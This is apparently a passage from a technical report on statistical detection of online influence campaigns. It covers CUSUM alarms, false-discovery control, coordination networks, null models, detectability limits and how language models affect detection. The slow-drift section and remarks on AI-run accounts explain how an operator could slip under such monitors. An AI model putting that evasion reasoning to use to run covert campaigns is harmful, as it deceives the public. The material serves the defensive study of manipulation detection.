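The statistician E. S. Page suggested adding up deviations over time instead. Under his cumulative-sum rule, usually shortened to CUSUM, the analyst updates a running total with each observation:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The total S_t triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit h. The constant k is an allowance for noise. On ordinary days z is usually below k, so the total falls back towards zero. It can't go below zero, so a quiet month can't offset a later rise. For a two-sided rule, analysts also run a second total with the sign of z reversed, which detects unexplained falls.

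Analysts usually set k to half the shift they want to catch. If the mean of z moves from 0 to μ, the log of the likelihood ratio is μ(z − μ/2). This measures how much better an observation fits the changed state than the normal one. For a shift of one standard deviation it equals z − 0.5, so with k = 0.5 the running total adds up the evidence that the change has happened.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, works through 15 simulated observations whose mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. None of the 15 crosses the three-standard-deviation line. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, however, the upper total climbs from 0.14 to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, and gives an alarm on the fifth observation after the change. The chapter also compares the average number of observations before an alarm under the two rules, both in their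 two-sided versions:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Single observation beyond ±3 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM gives fewer false alarms and still catches a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast. It is slightly slower to catch very large shifts, so quality engineers often run both rules together.

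### Delay against false alarms

The detection delay is the time between the start of a change and the alarm. Raising h makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay. Halme and Koivunen give the shortest achievable delay as roughly ln γ / I for large γ, where γ is the average time between false alarms. Here I measures how different the data look after the change, and for a shift of μ standard deviations in normal data it equals μ²/2. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 4.6 days to the delay for a shift of one standard deviation, and about 18 days for a shift of half that size.

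No rule can remove the trade-off between delay and false alarms. When analysts know the distributions before and after the change, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms. Better forecasts shorten the delay much more than a better rule could. Halving the forecast error doubles μ, which cuts the delay to about a quarter.

The delays are counted in observations, so a monitor that uses daily data can't catch anything that is over in a day. One of Storm-1516's fraudulent videos in October reached a large audience within 24 hours. Hourly counts could in principle catch such a video, but they also create 24 times as many opportunities for a false alarm.

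### Why most alarms would be wrong

False alarms become a serious problem when a monitor tracks many series and campaigns are rare. Suppose it checks 1,000 series every day for z > 3. Even with no campaigns, it would raise about 493 false alarms a year (1,000 × 365 × 0.00135). Now suppose that ten campaigns occur during the year, and that each raises one series by three standard deviations for one day. Each has an even chance of exceeding the threshold, so the monitor catches five on average. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is then 5 out of 498, or about 1 per cent, even though the rule leaves 99.865 per cent of undisturbed series unflagged on any single day.

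Raising the threshold to z > 5 cuts false alarms to about one every ten years, but it also cuts the chance of catching a one-day shift of three standard deviations from 50 per cent to 2 per cent. At that rate, the monitor would find one of these campaigns about every four years.

Even this poor bargain assumes that forecast errors are normally distributed, and online activity has much heavier tails. A celebrity's joke or a football result can multiply a count overnight. To see how much this matters, replace the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one that has the same standard deviation (Student's t with five degrees of freedom):

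| Threshold | Campaigns caught, of 10 | False alarms a year, normal errors | Share of alarms correct | False alarms a year, heavy tails | Share of alarms correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z > 3 | 5 | 493 | 1% | 2,140 | 0.2% |
| z > 4 | 1 to 2 | 12 | 12% | 652 | 0.2% |
| z > 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 69% | 242 | 0.1% |

When daily counts have heavy tails, raising the threshold doesn't improve the share of alarms that are correct. Doing so excludes real campaigns about as fast as false alarms, because ordinary news causes nearly all of the most extreme days. Analysts can reduce the problem by taking logarithms of the counts or by setting thresholds from the extremes they have observed, but a few years of data contain few extremes.

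Lasting campaigns are easier to detect. With a threshold of h = 5, two-sided CUSUM would give about 785 false alarms a year across the 1,000 series, no better than the simple rule. Raising h to about 11.6 would reduce this to one a year across all of them, and the monitor would still catch a lasting shift of one standard deviation after about 24 days. That might well be fast enough to catch an operator who needs months to build an audience, but it would be too slow for one who needs a single evening. These figures again assume normal, independent errors.

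Errors are rarely independent. If today's error is correlated with yesterday's, high values follow one another and the running total climbs without any campaign. If the correlation is 0.5 between successive days and fades steadily at longer gaps, a long sum of errors has three times the variance it would have if the days were independent, so false alarms come much more often than every 465 days. The series are also correlated with one another. A televised debate could push 200 of them over the threshold on one evening, which would hide a real campaign that began that night. Correlation between series also makes their agreement much weaker evidence than it appears.

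### Grouping series and controlling false discoveries

Analysts can reduce the number of tests by grouping series that a campaign would probably move together, such as posts, replies and new accounts on one topic. Averaging the series in a group also makes a shared rise easier to detect, because random errors partly cancel. If nine independent series each rise by one standard deviation, their average rises by three of its own standard deviations. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) derives a similar gain for coordinated accounts, with the detection threshold falling in proportion to 1/√M when investigators combine M kinds of signal.

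The gain is smaller when the series are correlated. If each pair of the nine series has a correlation of 0.3, the average rises by only 1.6 of its standard deviations. Grouping can also hide a campaign that affects only one series, since its effect on the average is a ninth as large. Halme and Koivunen simulated changes affecting 1, 25, 50 or 100 of 100 data streams, keeping the total strength of the change constant. Methods designed for changes in a few streams detected the change fastest when it affected only one, but lost their advantage as more were affected, while a method that pools weak evidence across many streams improved. An analyst who doesn't know what kind of campaign to expect could run one method of each type, but this would cause more false alarms or require a higher threshold for both.

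Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported series that have not changed. In the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the analyst ranks the day's 1,000 series from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a deviation at least that large arising by chance. For a false discovery rate of 10 per cent, the first series needs a p-value of at most 0.0001, the second at most 0.0002, and so on. The analyst reports every series down to the lowest-ranked one that meets its limit. A lone series must reach about z = 3.7, but if twenty stand out together, 2.9 is enough for all of them, so the procedure suits campaigns that leave traces in many series.

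Even with a rate of 10 per cent each day, most of a year's alarms would be false. Any report on a day when nothing has happened is false, and with independent series the monitor would make such reports on about one quiet day in ten, or about 36 days a year. It would catch two or three of the ten one-day campaigns, so only about 6 per cent of its reports would be correct. That is several times better than the simple threshold, but far below the 90 per cent that the name suggests.

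Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove a general version of this point. Any procedure with a finite average time to a false alarm has a worst-case false discovery rate of one. Their proof considers the case where nothing ever changes. The procedure still eventually raises an alarm, and everything it reports at that moment is false, however long the wait has been.

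As a compromise, Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose dividing the error rate by the expected monitoring time, which they call "error over patience". If an analyst keeps this measure below 0.001 per day, the false discovery rate is at most 10 per cent for any stopping rule that takes 100 days or less on average, and the average wait for a first false alarm when nothing changes is at least 1,000 days. They build a procedure with this guarantee in which strong evidence in some series lowers the alarm threshold for others. In their simulations it outperformed a version with one common threshold, even with heavy-tailed data and dependent counts. They also find that identifying which series have changed can take longer than establishing that at least one has. A monitoring team would need to know which series have changed to begin an investigation.

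### Slow drift

All of these rules compare new data with a baseline, and a patient operator can move the baseline. Suppose a monitor forecasts each day's value as the mean of the previous 28 days, so that it adapts to growth and changing habits. An operator increases its activity slightly each day, raising the series by 0.03 standard deviations a day and about 11 over a year. The trailing mean rises too. Its data are 14.5 days old on average, so the increase never puts the series more than 14.5 × 0.03, or about 0.44, standard deviations above its forecast. That is below k = 0.5, so the running total tends to shrink.

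The drift still causes some alarms, because random noise sometimes lifts the total over the limit. If the trailing mean is treated as exact, the series would give an alarm roughly every 50 days, compared with every 465 days without the drift. Seven alarms a year from one series would be a strong clue for an analyst who kept count, but an analyst who judged each alarm separately would find a deviation of half a standard deviation and probably dismiss it. A more patient operator could avoid even this by moving the series only 0.01 standard deviations a day. The series would still move by 3.7 standard deviations in a year, but it would give an alarm only about every nine months, which would probably not stand out.

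The usual remedy is to keep a fixed reference period as well, because the operator can't influence data that the analyst has already stored. The faster drift would pass k after 17 days and set off an alarm after about five weeks if the analyst compared it with last January's mean instead of last month's.

Given enough time, almost every series will drift from its reference period, even without manipulation, so a rule that flags any difference will eventually flag nearly all of them. The analyst needs to ask whether the difference is big enough to matter.

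### Testing for changes that matter

*Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (Bastian, Kutta and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal test of whether a deviation is large enough to matter. The analyst chooses a tolerance Δ, which conventional tests in effect set to zero. The null hypothesis is that the mean stays within Δ of its value in a fixed benchmark period, however often it moves within that range.

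After each new observation, software compares the averages of adjacent blocks of data, using blocks of many lengths, to find when the mean last changed. It then averages all the observations since that change. Finally, it compares this recent average with the benchmark and raises an alarm if the gap exceeds Δ by more than chance would explain. The analyst can also leave Δ unspecified and track the largest deviation from the benchmark that the data establish at the 5 per cent level.

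Bastian and colleagues applied it to 625 German opinion polls from April 2020 to January 2023, using the first 62 as the benchmark. For comparison, they ran four conventional tests on support for the Greens and for the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU). All four raised an alarm and stopped within 35 polls of the start of monitoring, one of them after a single poll of the Greens' support. All had stopped by early October 2020, so they missed every large swing of the 2021 election year. They stopped so early because their null hypothesis was that party support is perfectly constant, which is never true, so they correctly rejected it almost at once.

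The new method continued monitoring and, on 22 March 2021, detected a fall in CDU/CSU support that it dated to 15 February, around the time of a lockdown extension and corruption allegations. The established deviation jumped from about 0.75 percentage points to 2, and then to almost 4 as more polls came in. Across the two parties, the method detected most of the shifts it found between two weeks and two and a half months after they began. The slowest detection took three and a half months, from 7 December 2021 to 22 March 2022.

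Whether such delays are acceptable depends on how close the vote is. The method dated a change in Green support to 1 August 2021 but did not detect it until 12 September, six weeks later and two weeks before the federal election. Bastian and colleagues mention several events that might be related, including the party's disqualification in the state of Saarland and a concerted advertising campaign against it. The polls can't separate the effects of these two events, so investigators alerted by the method would have had two weeks to find the cause before the vote.

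The choice of benchmark also affects the results. The CDU/CSU began the period at a polling high, so every later deviation was negative. The Greens' benchmark was relatively unstable, and the method detected two changes soon after monitoring began. Starting in a different month could have produced a different set of deviations.

Even so, testing for relevant changes is probably the best available answer to slow drift. A CUSUM rule is certain to give a false alarm eventually, whereas this test aims to keep the probability of ever giving one at or below 5 per cent. If a monitor ran it on 1,000 series that all stayed within their tolerances, it should give at most about 50 false alarms in total, no matter how many years it ran. In simulations, the false-alarm rate exceeded 5 per cent only in a few runs with a very short benchmark period.

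The difficulty is choosing the tolerance, Δ. Doctors know roughly which blood sugar levels are dangerous, so Bastian and colleagues could set a medically sensible tolerance when they ran the method on a diabetic volunteer's readings. It gave no alarm over about two days, whereas all four conventional tests raised one within 39 readings, while his glucose was still in the normal range. Nobody has an equivalent figure for politics. A tolerance of two percentage points would prevent alarms over most ordinary movement in the polls, but it would also miss a covert campaign that shifted them by one point and decided a close election.

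### The record of disease surveillance

Disease surveillance has the longest record of using such alarms in practice. Its best-known failure is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate flu levels in the United States from Google searches. Engineers tested 50 million search terms to find those that best matched 1,152 data points on doctor visits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). With so many candidates and so few data points, some terms matched only because they were popular in winter. The system missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season.

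Google revised its flu model, but from August 2011 the estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks. In early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figure. Projecting forward from three-week-old CDC data gave better results. One likely cause of the overestimates was Google's redesign of its search engine, which had begun to suggest related searches and show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes could increase flu-related searches without anyone being ill. Social media platforms change their products just as often, and a new recommendation algorithm could set off alarms in hundreds of series overnight.

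The search data were still useful as a supplement. Combining them with the CDC's counts of doctor visits, which arrived a couple of weeks late, cut the average error to less than half that of Google's estimates alone. But this correction was possible only because the CDC counts were reliable. Nobody publishes a reliable weekly count of influence operations, so a badly calibrated monitor for manipulation could be wrong for 100 weeks without anyone noticing.

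The Delphi Research Group at Carnegie Mellon University collects public health data from across the United States and has to check up to 5 million data points a day. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's trial of standard alerts, which used z-scores calculated over a rolling window. The system produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. Staff soon abandoned it and went back to looking through charts by hand, often guided by the news. One complaint was that when a day's alerts were dull, they couldn't tell whether the country was healthy or the thresholds were wrong.

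Delphi replaced the threshold with a ranking. Software scores every data point by how far it departs from expectation, and reviewers start at the top of the list and stop when the entries are no longer interesting. The first version left thousands of points tied for first place, so Joshi developed a scoring method that separates them using extreme value statistics and the nesting of counties within states. *Data Monitoring for Large Scale Public Health Data* (Joshi, 2025) reports that this ranking made reviewers 9.1 times as fast at finding notable outliers. Using the ranking and a new interface, they identified about 200 significant outbreaks, data faults or changes in disease patterns from a flow of 15 million new data points a week.

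In *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking*, Joshi, Gormley and colleagues report a three-month evaluation in which reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as before. The comparison was with the manual charts that staff had fallen back on, although the abstract presents the result as a gain over alert-based methods. The gain was fivefold over an earlier ranking prototype with a basic display. Only three reviewers took part, and the group that built the system also evaluated it. Still, the improvement is too large to be an accident, and the system has stayed in daily use through several data outages.

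Reviewers rarely misjudged the events they looked at. Joshi and colleagues think far more errors came from events ranked too low on the list for anyone to see. They cite public health practitioners who prefer early, sensitive detection to a high share of correct alarms. That preference is reasonable when checking an alarm takes a few minutes of looking at a chart.

The same approach would give a manipulation monitor a workload its staff could handle. Suppose a team checks the five most unusual of the 1,000 series every day. If errors are normally distributed, a series that a campaign has raised by three standard deviations would rank in the top five about two-thirds of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a threshold of z > 3. But the team would make 1,825 checks a year to find six or seven of the ten campaigns, so fewer than one check in 250 would find a campaign. Delphi's reviewers had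 much better odds, because outbreaks and reporting faults are common and both count as finds. They could also often confirm an event by looking at neighbouring counties.

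## Unusual coordination among accounts

A daily count can't show whether 900 posts came from 900 people or from one operator with 900 accounts. To tell the difference, researchers compare accounts and look for coordination, meaning similarity or synchrony beyond what independent behaviour would produce. This comparison doesn't require past data free of manipulation, so in principle it could expose a campaign that was already running when monitoring began. It might also catch a two-sided campaign like IntelEye's.

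Each account in a coordinated group can look ordinary on its own. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) assume that genuine users act more or less independently, and treat "a surprising lack of independence" as evidence of coordination. For example, it is unremarkable for one account to change its username, but they found 23 Twitter accounts that had taken the same username within five days.

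### Building a similarity network

Researchers begin with a table of which accounts shared which items. The items can be links, hashtags, reposted messages, images or the time slots in which an account posted. Sharing a common item is weak evidence of coordination, so researchers usually give rare items more weight. One standard weight is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a link shared by 5,000 gets a weight of 1.1, and one shared by ten gets 6.9.

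Each account then has a list of weighted items, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same items in the same proportions). For example, if two accounts each post one popular link and one rare link, with the weights above, their similarity is 0.02 when they have only the popular link in common and 0.98 when they have only the rare one in common. Researchers connect every pair of accounts with a high enough similarity and treat the resulting groups as suspects.

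Pacheco and colleagues used a stricter rule on tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections. They connected two accounts only if both had posted an identical sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day, and found 1,809 such accounts. They chose hashtags partly because an operator can use a language model to reword a message but still needs the same hashtags to reach the same audience.

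The time window within which two actions count as shared strongly affects what this procedure finds. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) compares earlier methods whose windows range from five minutes to seven days. A short window misses accounts that post hours apart, while a long one connects people who merely read the same morning news. *Setting the clock* (2026) points out that the window therefore determines whether a similarity counts as coordination or coincidence.

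The other choice is how similar two accounts must be to count as coordinated. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey, lists more than 40 studies that use a fixed threshold. Other studies keep a percentage of the most similar pairs, such as the top 0.5 or 1 per cent in most of Pacheco and colleagues' case studies, or the top 0.001 per cent in *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026). Neither rule tests whether the similarity is greater than we would expect from accounts acting independently. Even if every account on a platform acted alone, some pairs would still be in the top 1 per cent.

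Studies that lack a control group can report coordination that later tests don't support. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported that the operations of thirteen states were deliberately working together on Twitter. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with a control group of ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. Accounts run by Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had seemed to repost Qatar's unusually often, but the difference from the control group was well within chance (p = 0.49). No pair of states stood out in any of the 197 tests. The states may still have cooperated in ways that these tests can't detect, but the original evidence mostly showed that people interested in the same events interact.

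### Comparing similarity with chance

A control group helps when researchers already know which accounts to investigate. To search a whole population, they need a null model, a statistical description of how accounts would behave if they acted independently. Pacheco and colleagues left this for future work, and two of them took it up in Silva, Pote and colleagues' *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026). The method has five steps:

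1. Write down every use of an item as a row with two entries, the account and the item. Do this separately for reposts, hashtags and links.
2. Keep the column of accounts fixed and shuffle the column of items. Each account is still as active as before and each item still as popular, but who shared what is now random.
3. Calculate similarities between randomised accounts that are as active as the two real ones, 100,000 times.
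4. Count the random similarities that are at least as high as the real one. If there are β of them, the pair's p-value is (1 + β) / 100,001.
5. Multiply each pair's p-values for reposts, hashtags and links. Then multiply the results across all of an account's partners, and rank accounts from the smallest product to the largest.

A full shuffle would take too long for step 2, so Silva and colleagues approximate it by drawing items at random in proportion to their popularity.

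Two pairs of accounts from a dataset on a Cuban operation show why the shuffling matters. Both pairs had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. For the less active pair, fewer than 1 per cent of random similarities were as high. For the more active pair, more than 90 per cent were, so its accounts were less alike than chance would usually make them. Busy accounts overlap because they use so many hashtags. The median similarity between two random accounts rises from about 0.2 when each has used hashtags ten times to above 0.9 when each has used them 500 times. A fixed threshold of, say, 0.7 would flag many accounts just for being busy.

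Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of the method on nine operations, using datasets with about 152,000 accounts, of which about 10,000 belonged to the operations. They measured performance by the AUC, or area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen account from the operation ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary account. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and a random ranking has 0.5. The version described above did best, with a mean of about 0.75, but the results varied enormously:

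| Operation | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Venezuela 1 | 1.00 |
| Cuba | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 0.93 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 0.76 |
| China 1 | 0.67 |
| Iran 4 | 0.63 |
| Iran 1 | 0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 0.34 |

In the Iran 6 dataset, the method ranked an ordinary account as more suspicious than one of the operation's accounts about two times in three. Other versions of the method did worse on this dataset, with an AUC as low as 0.22. Reversing the ranking would correct this, but an analyst looking for a new operation would not know whether to reverse it.

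The average also overstates what a monitor could expect. Silva and colleagues ranked only accounts with enough activity to compare, which left about 10,000 of the 152,000. This excluded about half of the operations' own accounts, so the method could not have found them. About half of the remaining accounts belonged to an operation. On a real platform that share would be tiny, so most of the accounts near the top of the list would probably be innocent, just as most alarms about rare campaigns are wrong.

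Another weakness of step 5 is that each additional partner can lower an account's product but never raise it. An account with 100 partners at an unremarkable p = 0.5 has a product of about 10⁻³⁰, so it ranks as more suspicious than an account with five partners at p = 0.001, whose product is 10⁻¹⁵. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the products are not calibrated probabilities and use them only to rank accounts, but even the ranking may partly reflect how many partners an account has.

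The null model also doesn't account for people's interests. Two chess enthusiasts share links that most people never see, so their overlap looks very surprising compared with a shuffle of the whole population. Coordination detectors don't entirely avoid the problem of baselines that already contain manipulation either, because analysts have to estimate each item's popularity from data that may include the operation's own posts. If an operator is responsible for much of a hashtag's use, the hashtag looks popular, and the operator's accounts look less suspicious for all using it.

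### How small a group anyone could find

Some groups are too small or too loosely coordinated for any method to find. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä calculate these limits in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*. They use a table with a row and a column for each of n accounts. Each cell contains a score for one pair, −ln p − 1, where p is the pair's p-value. If all the accounts act independently, the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If k of the accounts are secretly coordinating, the mean score for pairs within that group rises to μ, the signal strength, which measures how closely they coordinate. In their model, the median p-value for these pairs is 0.5^(1 + μ), so it falls from 0.5 with no signal to 0.25 when μ = 1.

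An analyst who sees only the table has to decide whether it contains such a group. Detection is impossible when

μ < the smaller of √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)) and √2 · n / k²

and easy when

μ ≥ the smaller of √n / (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1)).

Detection is hard between the two limits. "Impossible" here means that for any test, the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to at least 34 per cent. "Easy" means that a fast calculation works, either adding up all the scores or finding the table's largest eigenvalue, which a hidden group increases. In the hard range these fast calculations fail. An exhaustive search through every possible group would succeed in much of that range, but nobody could carry it out.

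Take n = 10,000 and k = 100. For the first limit, the two expressions equal 0.305 and 1.41, so detection is impossible below about 0.31. For the second they equal 1.01 and 1.43, so it is easy above about 1.01. Between these values, the analyst would have to check more than 10²⁴¹ possible groups. The same formulas give these limits for other cases:

| Accounts searched | Hidden group | Impossible below | Easy above |
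| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 35 | 0.58 | 2.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.43 | 10.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

A group of 35 accounts, the size of the Iranian meme network that Meta removed, is easy to detect only if its signal is nearly three times as strong as a group of 100 would need. Searching a million accounts instead of 10,000 raises the easy limit tenfold, so the median p-value between members would have to be about 0.0005. The impossible limit rises by only about 40 per cent, so most of the extra difficulty is computational. This strongly favours searching one topic or community at a time. But someone has to choose where to search, and a method that depends on guessing well is closer to an ordinary investigation than to population-level monitoring.

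Combining M types of trace divides both limits by √M if the signals are independent and equally strong. With four types, such as links, hashtags, reposts and replies, the limits for 100 accounts among 10,000 would halve to about 0.15 and 0.51.

### Tests on known operations

Iannucci and colleagues compared these predictions with 26 known operations, using seven types of trace. They measured how soon one account acted on an item after another account had, and then randomised the times. The result depends on which timing patterns the analyst regards as ordinary, so they tried four null models on each of about 200 combinations of an operation and a type of trace. They also tried to identify the operations' accounts and scored the results by F1, which combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation with the share of the operation's accounts that are flagged. A perfect score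 is 1.

| What the null model treats as ordinary | Combinations where detection is easy | Median F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the overall period of activity | 84% | 0.36 |
| The period when each account is active | 81% | 0.40 |
| Each account's dates and daily rhythm | 54% | 0.24 |
| The burst of attention that each item receives | 36% | 0.18 |

The cruder models did better, even though they wrongly flag ordinary daily rhythms and reactions to the news as suspicious. Iannucci and colleagues suspect the benchmark is partly responsible. It includes at most 100 posts from each ordinary user, all from dates when the operation was active, so the ordinary accounts' timing differs from the operations' for reasons unrelated to coordination. Platforms may also have caught only the operations that made little effort to hide their timing. In either case, the better scores probably wouldn't carry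 over to live monitoring.

The models that allow for more innocent explanations have the opposite problem and can miss coordination. The one that allows for bursts of attention should prevent false alarms about breaking news, but it found no signal in half of the combinations. This was partly because many links and posts in the sample had only two users, which left no other users to compare them with. The model would also tend to miss an operator who posts whenever a story is already spreading.

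Combining traces helped less than the formula predicts. Two accounts that shared any traces usually shared only one or two of the seven types, and different parts of an operation used different types. When each pair's p-values were pooled across types, 18 to 23 of the 26 operations were easy to detect, depending on the null model, but every one of those was already easy to detect from at least one type alone.

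The most important result for monitoring is that dense clusters, the tight groups of similar accounts that researchers often present as evidence of a campaign, turned up almost everywhere. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever it found one would therefore raise alarms almost constantly. With the null model based on daily rhythms, there were 51 combinations in which detection should have been impossible, yet software found a cluster denser than chance in 47 of them. Only 15 of the 51 had a cluster that contained more of the operation's accounts than a random selection of the same size would. When the researchers combined all seven traces, the groups they extracted consisted mostly of ordinary accounts, which were more tightly synchronised than the operation itself.

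A monitor could instead learn how clusters of accounts in an operation differ from those in ordinary communities. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) built new networks for every day from 2018 to 2019 and summarised each day with 42 statistics, such as the number of connected accounts. They then trained a classifier to separate ten state-linked operations from four legitimate communities: the US Congress, the UK Parliament, security researchers and a random set of users.

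The classifier achieved an F1 of 0.98 on later activity from operations it had already seen. Its F1 fell to 0.71 on unfamiliar operations and communities, and only 60 per cent of its flags were correct, even though the test had just three legitimate communities for every operation. Only 28 per cent were correct when there were nine legitimate communities for every operation and fewer operations to learn from. Vargas and colleagues found that operations' tactics differed widely and sometimes changed partway through, so past campaigns were a poor guide to new ones.

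### What AI changes

All of these tests use operations from before modern chatbots, when giving every account its own wording took a lot of labour. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested campaigns written by a language model. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the Israel-Gaza and Israel-Iran conflicts from March to August 2025. They then had a model write campaigns about invented organisations and vague rumours, and added 5 to 20 fake channels at a time to the collected data, without posting any of this on Telegram. Because they had made the campaigns themselves, they knew exactly which channels were involved, which is never certain when researchers rely on the accounts that platforms remove.

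Detectors that look for surface overlap, such as identical wording or simultaneous posts, worked only on campaigns that left that particular trace and did little better than chance on the others. A detector that compares the meaning of messages did much better. It found every campaign that repeated its message frequently, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. The set-up may have helped, since one model also wrote the fake channels' everyday posts in reaction to the same headlines, which probably made the channels more alike than a careful operator's would be.

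Even so, the detector mostly missed quiet campaigns. In the hardest case its AUC was still 0.87, well above the average for Silva and colleagues' method. But on average across three versions of the test, only 3 per cent of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. The fake channels ranked above most ordinary channels but below the few ordinary channels that most resembled one another. A detector can therefore have a high AUC even when almost all the channels it ranks as most suspicious are ordinary.

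These errors also fell unevenly across political perspectives. Catching 80 per cent of the fake channels in the hardest case would have meant wrongly flagging 17 per cent of ordinary channels overall, including 27 per cent of those aligned with Iran, 16 per cent of pro-Russian ones, 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab ones, and no Israeli ones. By contrast, a simpler detector based on shared words flagged 62.5 per cent of Israeli channels and 8 per cent of Palestinian and Arab ones during the war between Israel and Iran. There were only eight Israeli channels, so the exact figures mean little. But similar unevenness would probably appear elsewhere, because the detectors flag channels that relay the same agencies or echo one another, and some political communities do this more than others.

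Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation of Telegram, with 100 AI-run channels modelled on real ones, and added campaigns to it. Every detector failed. The detector that compares meaning had an AUC of about 0.6 on a type of campaign that it had found perfectly in the real data. This was partly because the fake channels posted more everyday material in the simulation, which diluted the signal, but mainly because all the simulated channels used the same language model and reacted to the same news feed. The median ordinary channel therefore scored about 40 times higher for similarity to others than the median real channel did, so the campaign didn't stand out.

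A researcher who had used only the simulation would have concluded that comparing meaning is useless, so tests in simulated populations need to be checked against real data. Real discussions could also become more uniform, and campaigns harder to pick out, if ordinary people increasingly let chatbots write their posts. A 40-fold change seems very unlikely, because real people use different models and have different things to say, but even a modest increase would make more ordinary channels look coordinated.

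AI could also make some campaigns easier to detect. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) simulated a social network of 50 AI agents. Ten had instructions to promote a candidate and a hashtag, but none on how to work together. When these ten learned who their teammates were, they began to repost the same messages and their posts became more alike. They coordinated almost as closely as agents that regularly discussed and voted on strategy. An operator who gives a swarm only a goal and a list of members might therefore accidentally produce the visible patterns of older campaigns. However, the simulated agents had no instructions to avoid detection, which an operator worried about detectors would presumably give.

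### Fans, protesters and breaking news

Better statistics can't prevent every false alarm, because many groups of genuine people coordinate. A null model tests whether accounts act independently. Fans organising a joint action do not, so a detector that flags them has correctly identified coordination, but that doesn't show whether anyone is deceiving the public.

In 2020, fans of Korean pop music flooded hashtags opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement with clips of their favourite singers. According to The Intercept (2020), fans of the band BTS also matched its $1 million donation to groups supporting the movement in about 24 hours. On a similarity network, this would probably look much like an influence operation, because many accounts pushed the same hashtags and similar content within hours. But the participants were open about being fans and organised in public.

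Protest movements cause the same difficulty, and a real operation may be active in the same debate. Pacheco and colleagues examined images that Twitter users shared about the Hong Kong protests and found three clusters totaling 315 accounts. One cluster supported the protests and two opposed them. The method can't establish whether a hidden operator ran any of the clusters or whether their members were committed citizens sharing the same pictures. In their midterm data, the largest cluster on one day was 404 accounts using an app to send Donald Trump messages about gun deaths. The posts were automated and highly similar, but installing such an app is more like signing a petition than deceiving people.

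Grouping accounts by similarity can even put opponents in the same cluster. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) studied TikTok around an election and found clusters that included users who had adopted a party's hashtag to criticise it. Other clusters were the party's official accounts running its campaign. Share buttons on news sites can also make unrelated accounts look coordinated, since everyone who clicks one posts the same text.

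During breaking news, many people can post at the same time without organising. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Israel and Iran, the Telegram channels in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's collection posted about ten times as many messages on the region's conflicts as on a typical day that summer. Even on ordinary days, a tenth of forwards between channels come within about two minutes of the original post, and a two-minute window would count all of these as synchronised.

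Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which their classifier most often mistook a legitimate community for an operation. Three had obvious causes. Members of Congress were reacting to the State of the Union address and to Trump's declaration of a national emergency, and British MPs were marking Remembrance Sunday. An analyst could use a calendar to exclude such dates or recognise them at once. The other seven days had no identifiable cause and relatively little coordinated activity, so a calendar would not have helped.

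One possible answer is to flag only synchrony too precise for people to achieve by hand. *A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media* (2021) takes this approach, and argues that people should still review the results and correct mistakes. This approach would avoid flagging many fans and protesters, but not users of the gun-control app or politicians whose staff schedule posts in advance. It would also miss AI-run accounts that post at irregular hours, the kind that most worries Schroeder and colleagues.

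It is more reliable to treat a coordinated cluster as a lead and then find out who controls the accounts. Platforms can check logins and payments, but outside researchers rarely have access to these records. Investigators also need to find out whether the cluster has any effect. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) measured how far coordinated accounts spread messages during the 2019 British election and found that their influence was limited. In a separate analysis, they found that the influence of state-backed operations varied greatly, and that some operations' accounts were as well placed to spread messages as the most central users in the network.

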